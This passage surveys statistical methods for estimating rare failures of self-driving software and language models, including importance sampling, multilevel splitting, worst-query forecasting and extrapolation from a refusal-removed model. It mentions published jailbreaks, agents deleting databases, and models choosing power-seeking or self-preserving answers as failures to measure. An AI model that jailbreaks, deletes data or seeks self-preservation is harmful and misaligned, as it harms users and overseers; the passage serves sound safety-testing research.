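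O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to tilt the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles. The tilted runs produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary runs. For an event with a probability of around 10⁻⁵, 100,000 tilted runs gave a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 14 × 10⁻⁶ for the same number of ordinary runs. But the researchers stress that the probability is meaningful only if the distribution of traffic can be estimated. Their recordings contained only human drivers, who may drive differently around a self-driving car.

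More recent work tries to correct the way the fitted model produces crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that a model fitted to ordinary driving may not produce crashes at the real rate. It therefore lets simulated drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle, and adjusts how often this happens until the mix of crashes matches real statistics.

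The tilt changes the behaviour of whichever car is most likely to cause a crash at each moment. To weight a run, the tester divides the probability of the surrounding cars' actions under the traffic model by their probability under the tilt at each time step, then multiplies these ratios together. The software under test responds to any situation in the same way under both distributions, so its probabilities cancel and the tester can treat it as a black box.

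*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The simulation had been calibrated to crash statistics, so this match isn't an independent check. The open-source driving system they tested crashed about 3,000 times per million miles. Crashes that frequent aren't rare events, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work for software as safe as a human driver. Liu and colleagues also gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles, bypassing its cameras and other sensors.

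Testers of chatbots can similarly have a language model play the user, but these simulated users differ a lot from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) scored how closely simulated users matched people. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while people scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, gave all their information at the start, and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. An agent that misbehaves only after a long argument with a confused user would look safer in tests with these simulated users than it is.

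*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of error. A simulator can produce behaviour that real users rarely show, or fail to produce behaviour that they do show. The second kind is worse for a rare-event estimate because no number of simulated conversations will reveal failures that depend on the missing behaviour. The study found large gaps between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing tasks, though combining simulators with different strengths narrowed them.

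*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that each simulated conversation can look realistic even when the collection as a whole has the wrong mix, so reading them one at a time may not reveal the problem. The paper instead compares simulated users with real ones on the same tasks, using about 1,000 real conversations. That sample can reveal common differences, but it is far too small to check behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations.

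### Tilting only the model's part

In the driving tests, the tester tilts only the surroundings, but with a language model, the tester can instead tilt only the model. Angell and colleagues propose this for conversations with several turns, although they tested only single answers.

Let u₁, u₂, … be the user's messages and y₁, y₂, … the model's replies. Write D for the distribution of first messages and U for the probability of each later message given the conversation so far. With the original model P, the probability of a conversation with two replies is

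D(u₁) · P(y₁ | u₁) · U(u₂ | u₁, y₁) · P(y₂ | u₁, y₁, u₂)

With the proposal Q in place of the original model, it is

D(u₁) · Q(y₁ | u₁) · U(u₂ | u₁, y₁) · Q(y₂ | u₁, y₁, u₂)

When we divide the first by the second, both D and U cancel. For n replies, this leaves

weight = product over t of P(yₜ | conversation so far) / Q(yₜ | conversation so far)

The failure rate is the average of this weight times f over conversations with the proposal, where f is 1 if the conversation contains a failure and 0 otherwise. The tester must be able to sample users' messages but doesn't need to know their probabilities. The same cancellation occurs for an agent that uses tools, with the tools' responses in place of the user's messages.

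For example, suppose an agent finds an ambiguous instruction in 1% of the folders it works on. When it does, it deletes a database with probability 10⁻⁵, so the failure rate is 10⁻⁷. The tester builds a proposal that deletes the database half the time after reading such an instruction and otherwise behaves like the original. Then 0.5% of runs fail, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the average over all runs is 10⁻⁷, the true failure rate. A relative error of 10% takes about 20,000 runs, compared with a billion for naive sampling. The tester only needs to draw real folders at random, without knowing that 1% of them contain the instruction.

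This doesn't help if the failure is rare because the surroundings are rare. If only one folder in a million contained the instruction, the tester would need about 200 million runs with the same proposal. Tilting the choice of folders as well would reduce that number, but then the weights would have to include the folders' probabilities, or at least the share of real folders that contain such an instruction.

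The cancellation also requires users and tools to respond to the proposal's actions as they would to the same actions by the original model. A recorded conversation is enough for the first new reply, but the next recorded message responds to the old reply. For an agent, the tester needs an environment that can be reset and rerun, such as a copy of a code repository. The environment also has to be isolated, because a proposal designed to delete databases should not have access to real ones.

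When the tools can't be copied, another language model can simulate their responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Another model, tasked with telling real sessions from simulated ones, picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. As with simulated users, a simulator whose responses look realistic can still give the wrong probabilities to rare events, such as an unusual error message.

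Small differences between the proposal and the original model at each token also add up over an agent's long runs, as they do in long answers, so the two should differ only at the few steps that lead to the failure.

### Adaptive users, attackers and shared failures

A model's release can change the inputs it receives. People give a more capable model harder tasks and more access to their files, and they learn which requests it refuses. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request harmfully with probability 10⁻⁶, and users in the logs give up after a refusal. If one refused user in a hundred now searches for a better wording, and the wording they find works once in a thousand tries, the failure rate rises elevenfold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Replaying old conversations wouldn't reveal this increase. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even skewed sampling would miss failures that come from new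 abilities if the old conversations don't make the model use those abilities.

Attackers are a more extreme case because they choose inputs to make the model fail. A jailbreak might have had a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ in last month's traffic. If someone publishes it and one user in a million pastes it in, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶ times the jailbreak's success rate, whatever the earlier estimate was. No useful factor c limits such a change. Against a determined attacker, the average over ordinary prompts matters much less than the effort needed to find a prompt that succeeds.

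Failures can also be correlated, because every copy of a model has the same weights. Take the earlier case of a billion uses a day and a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. If the failures are independent, 37% of days have none. Suppose instead that failures happen only on one day in a thousand, when a popular app adds an odd sentence to its users' prompts and 1,000 copies fail at once. The average is still one failure a day, so the failure rate is the same, but 99.9% of days have none. A thousand agents deleting databases on the same day could be far worse than a thousand deletions spread over about three years.

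Formulas that treat uses as independent would get the risk of such a day wrong. Angell and colleagues, for example, assume independent queries when they forecast the most dangerous query that a deployed model will receive. Shared failures also make the logs less informative than the same number of independent uses would be. A month of logs from this model would contain 30 billion uses but would have a 97% chance of including no day on which the app caused failures.

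## Which methods avoid choosing a tilt?

A tilt can be too weak, too strong or aimed at the wrong part of the failure region, and the draws often don't reveal the mistake. Multilevel splitting and extrapolation don't require a tilt. In multilevel splitting, the tester draws cases from the original distribution, keeps those that come closest to failing, and explores similar cases. In extrapolation, the tester measures failures that are common enough to count and extends the trend to the rare ones.

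### From one level to the next

Physicists invented splitting in the 1950s to study how particles pass through matter. Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, developed a version for structural engineers. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a case fails when its score s reaches the highest of the levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, then

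p = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1})

Nine factors of 0.1 give a probability of 10⁻⁹, and a tester can estimate each factor by counting. The hard part is drawing cases that have already passed the previous level. The usual procedure also finds the levels along the way:

1. Draw N cases from the original distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the cases reach.
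3. Discard the cases below that level, and copy the survivors at random until there are N cases again.
4. Change each copy through a series of small random moves. The Metropolis–Hastings rule keeps the moves consistent with the original distribution, and the tester rejects any move that takes the score below the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least a tenth of the cases fail. The estimate is 0.1 for every level set so far, multiplied by the share of the final cases that fail.

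In the ideal case, each set consists of N independent draws, and the relative variance of each factor is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. For large N these variances add. With p = 10⁻⁹ there are nine levels, so the total is 81/N, and a relative error of 10% takes 8,100 cases per level, or about 73,000 in all. Naive Monte Carlo would need 10¹¹. Squaring the probability to 10⁻¹⁸ doubles both the number of levels and the number of cases per level, so the total only quadruples.

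A well-chosen tilt still needs far fewer draws than splitting, about 690 for an event of this rarity in the example with averages of normal numbers. But splitting doesn't require a dominating point. For the event that a normal variable is above 3 or below −3.2, the score can rise as the variable approaches the nearer threshold. The top tenth of the first draws are then above 1.55 or below −1.75, so the survivors include cases on both sides. In the ideal case, splitting takes about 6,600 draws to reach a 10% relative error, compared with 82 billion for the tilt to 3.

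Splitting also works for the model that fails whenever a vector of 1,000 noise values is longer than 35. That model has far too many dominating points for a mixture of shifted normal distributions. With the vector's length as the score, splitting would take about 31,000 draws in the ideal case.

Setting the levels from the samples barely reduces the estimate's accuracy. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved that for large N the variance is the same as if the tester had known the best levels in advance. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the estimate is also unbiased if every replacement case is an exact, independent draw from above the level.

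### Scores and moves

The score doesn't have to define the failure exactly. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to option pricing, requires only that every path in the rare set reaches the top level. Other paths may reach it too, because a separate check at the end excludes them.

But splitting can fail as badly as a tilt when the score rises towards only some of the failures. Suppose a standard normal variable counts as a failure above 5 or below −4, so 99% of failures are on the left. The score rises steadily on the right, but on the left it stays at zero until the variable falls below −4. With 8,100 first draws, the chance that none is below −4 is 77%. All the survivors are then on the right, and the estimate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 110 times too low. If one first draw is below −4, the estimate is about four times too high.

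*Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the OpenTURNS software library, mentions published counterexamples of this kind and recommends using any knowledge of how the system behaves. Splitting is no better than naive sampling for isolated triggers, where no score rises as inputs get closer to the trigger.

The moves also need to change the copies enough. If they changed nothing, no copy could score higher than the best of the first N cases. If they change too little, the cases at each level are near-duplicates of a few ancestors, and the estimate is less precise than it would be with N independent cases. Cérou and Guyader's variance formula includes extra terms for this dependence, which vanish only if each moved case is independent of the one it was copied from.

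*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to image classifiers and other small networks. For a classifier, the score was the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one, which changes gradually as the image changes. The first test covered 500 properties that a six-input network for predicting whether two cars will collide should satisfy. Formal verification had shown that 172 of these could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while naive sampling with 10¹⁰ draws missed the eight rarest. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for naive sampling.

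Those runs used 10,000 cases and 1,000 moves per case at each level, or about ten million moves per level. The ideal figure of 73,000 draws for p = 10⁻⁹ does not count these moves. Webb and colleagues got acceptable accuracy with 250 moves per case on handwritten digits, but needed more on colour photographs, which have about four times as many input values. If a network never fails, the levels can keep rising forever, so their program stops and reports zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen limit.

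### Prompts built from Gaussian numbers

Small moves are easy to define for pixel values but not for text. RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, therefore builds each prompt from 200 independent standard normal numbers. A small language model, called the surrogate, provides the embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, RareTrap applies a fixed random rotation to the 200 numbers, rescales the result to match the spread of the embeddings, and picks the token with the nearest embedding. Splitting makes its small moves in these 200 numbers, and the tested model receives only the finished text.

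The method therefore works on commercial models without access to their internals. The score is any number computed from the answer. Eshra and colleagues studied answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that repeat the same short sequences almost endlessly. They tested ten open models on both behaviours and two commercial ones on length alone. These are some of the estimates with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate:

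| Model | Probability of a 20,000-token answer | Probability of extreme repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8 × 10⁻² | 6.4 × 10⁻² |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 6.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.7 × 10⁻² |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻² | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | not tested |

The Claude estimate took 3,700 answers. Plain sampling would find about one failure in that many, on average. With 1,000 cases per level, the ideal relative error is 17%. The real error is probably larger, because each surviving case starts a chain of only nine moves, so the cases at each level are correlated.

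Eshra and colleagues warn that these aren't deployment rates. The 40-token prompts need not form sentences, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. Changing the surrogate also changes the input distribution. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a 20,000-token answer was 0.55 with prompts built from its own embeddings and 0.009 with prompts built from Qwen's.

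Eshra and colleagues found that the estimates agreed with naive sampling in the four settings they checked, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. They also point out that tied scores can bias the result. For example, if many answers have the same length, the share that reaches a level may differ from the one-tenth that the calculation assumes.

### Splitting inside the model

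Parulekar and Liu use splitting to estimate the probability of a particular output token, the problem Wu and Hilton studied, but they change the model's final activations instead of the prompt. Their method, GA-AMLS, scores each activation vector by the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. It proposes changes using the gradient of the activations' estimated density, which keeps the vectors close to typical ones. The tester needs example prompts but not their probabilities, which avoids one of the main obstacles to tilting prompts.

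In exchange, the tester has to fit a probability distribution to the activations. Parulekar and Liu fit a separate Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one, to each rescaled coordinate. In their tuning runs, the median loss was about five times higher with a normal distribution. The final estimate is the failure probability under the fitted distribution, so splitting can't correct a poor fit. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal prompts to a mismatch in the tails. The moves can also reach activations that no actual prompt produces.

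They compared methods with a scoring rule of their own, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

loss = p^(α−2) × (integral from p to p̂ of (t − p)·(t + ε)^(−α) dt)

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The tester chooses α according to the relative cost of the two kinds of error. With ε close to zero, the losses are:

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
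|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

At α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss that Wu and Hilton used. The ranking of the methods depended on α. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition came first because it tends to overestimate.

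A method can do well at α = 2 without being more accurate. If its estimates are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, its average Itakura–Saito loss is 4.05. Multiplying every estimate by five reduces the loss to 1.62 but adds no information. A developer who worries more about underestimates could therefore start with the less biased method and multiply its estimates by an explicit safety factor.

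The errors in GA-AMLS's estimates also varied more from token to token. All the results come from models with at most four layers, so they don't show whether such a simple fitted distribution would be adequate for a large model.

### Splitting unfinished answers

When the prompt is fixed, the tester can split the answers while the model is still writing them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* adapts a method from molecular simulation. The method starts N answers, each with weight 1/N. At several checkpoints, it pauses the unfinished answers, sorts them into groups, and gives every group about the same number of copies. The copies in a group share that group's total weight equally, and the original model continues writing from each of them. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that fail.

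Suppose 1% of a model's answers begin with "Sure", one in a thousand of those is harmful, and no other answers are. The failure rate is then 10⁻⁵. Out of 1,000 unfinished answers, about ten begin with "Sure". If the tester separates these from the rest, each group gets 500 copies, and each "Sure" copy has a weight of 0.01/500, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. The run now produces 0.5 harmful answers on average instead of 0.01, and each counts one-fiftieth as much.

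This estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, and it needs no Metropolis–Hastings moves because the model itself supplies the variation. But the groups determine the precision. The paper measured the probability that TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, continues one opening with a toxic story. The reference probability was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and these are the estimated savings in samples compared with naive sampling:

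| How the method groups unfinished answers | Saving |
|---|---|
| Internal activations, then the toxicity score (best version shown) | 2.2 times |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 times |
| At random | 0.18 times |

Of these three, only the first beat naive sampling. The toxicity score works poorly early on because it is hard to tell from a few ordinary words how the story will end. The activations contain signs of the ending earlier, but using them requires access to the model's internals.

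The paper also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with five runs of 1,024 answers per request. For three requests with reference probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the average estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. These estimates were closer than those from a version of Angell and colleagues' steering method. However, naive sampling with the same total number of answers would have relative standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%. These failures are too common for the test to show much advantage over naive sampling.

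Weighted Ensemble samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. Lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling raised the reference probability for another opening from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The reused Weighted Ensemble samples gave estimates within 14% of the new value. Two methods with proposals built for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low, because those proposals rarely produced the answers that newly counted as failures.

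### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, extrapolate across queries. They first measure the elicitation probability of each test query (its own chance of producing the behaviour). They then ask how high the largest of these probabilities will be among many more queries. For a query with elicitation probability e, they compute the score

ψ = −ln(−ln e)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ becomes a straight line, aψ + b, when ψ is large. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the elicitation probability that about one query in n exceeds:

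−ln e(n) = C · n^(−k)

where k = −1/a and C = exp(b/a). For example, suppose the fitted line gives 10⁻⁶ for one query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The logarithm shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in n, so the forecast is about 0.002 for one query in 10,000 and 0.017 for one in 100,000.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 or more. To make this affordable, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling answers. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, compared with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores:

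| Forecast | Extreme-value fit | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by much more. The extreme-value fit underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

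In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but these behaviours were common enough to appear within a few hundred answers per query. They then forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would make Claude choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.06 powers of ten overall and 0.19 when no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not.

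The forecast in the last row of the table is closest to the failure rate p. The other two describe how risk varies between queries.

The experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000, and the fit relies on ten queries to represent all the more extreme ones. If one query in a million always causes a failure for a reason the others don't share, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, and the fitted line won't account for it. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure each query's elicitation probability with less compute, so tilting and extrapolation can work together.

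### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, in which the rare failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusal mechanism removed. They mix the two models' logits at every token:

mixed logits = α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (unsafe logits)

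The mixed model is the original model at α = 1 and the unsafe one at α = 0. They measure how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request at several values of α, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and extend the line to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 40% at α = 0.5, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7, it falls fourfold with each step of 0.1. The original model is three steps further on, so its forecast rate is 2.5% divided by 64, or about 0.04%.

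Each mixed model is a tilt, because mixing the logits multiplies each token's probability under the original model, P, by the exponential of (1 − α)·ln(U/P), where U is the token's probability under the unsafe model, and then renormalises. But Pernice and Aranguri rely on the straight line instead of weighting the answers, so they don't have to choose one tilt strength, and small mismatches in long answers can't produce enormous weights.

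They observed that line in their experiments, for compliance rates below 50%, and say it may not hold elsewhere. It fails badly in the example with 25 normal numbers, where each number has a mean of 1 under the unsafe version and 0 under the original. At α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the failure rates are 31%, 16%, 6.7% and 2.3%. A straight line through their logarithms predicts 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ at α = 1. The true value is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 480 times lower, because the logarithm falls faster as α rises.

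Their reported saving of up to 30 times comes from a test of ranking, which doesn't measure this kind of error. They took harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 answers, and separated those with at least one compliance in 100,000 answers from those with none. They measured how well each method's estimates ranked the first group above the second. Extrapolation ranked them as well as naive sampling did with up to 30 times more answers. But the ranking would be the same if every estimate were 480 times too high. The result therefore supports using the method to find the riskier requests, but is weaker evidence that the rates are accurate.

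It also beat importance sampling in this test, though the importance sampler used the unsafe model directly as the proposal, without the mixing and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares these methods with tilting. An unbiased method can still give an estimate that is far too low in most runs.

| Method | Access needed | What the tester must know | Unbiased? | How it fails |
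|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilting prompts or answers | Usually logits, gradients or model weights | The original probability of each case drawn, and a useful score | Yes, if the weights are exact and the proposal can produce every failure | The proposal rarely produces some failures, or the weights are very uneven |
| Splitting prompts (RareTrap) | Answers only | A way to generate and slightly change prompts, and a score that rises gradually | Only with ideal moves and no ties | The score leads away from some failures, or the moves change too little |
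| Splitting activations (GA-AMLS) | Model internals | Example prompts, and a fitted distribution of activations | Only if the fit and the moves are exact | The fitted tail is wrong, or no prompt produces the activations |
| Splitting unfinished answers (Weighted Ensemble) | Ability to pause and copy answers; internals for the best results | Early signs of failure | Yes, with any grouping | Uninformative groups make it worse than naive sampling |
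| Forecasting the worst query | Many answers per query, or token probabilities | Test queries from the right distribution | No | The largest risks don't follow the trend in the test queries |
| Extrapolating from a less safe model | Logits of both models | A related model that fails often | No | The logarithm of the failure rate doesn't follow a straight line |
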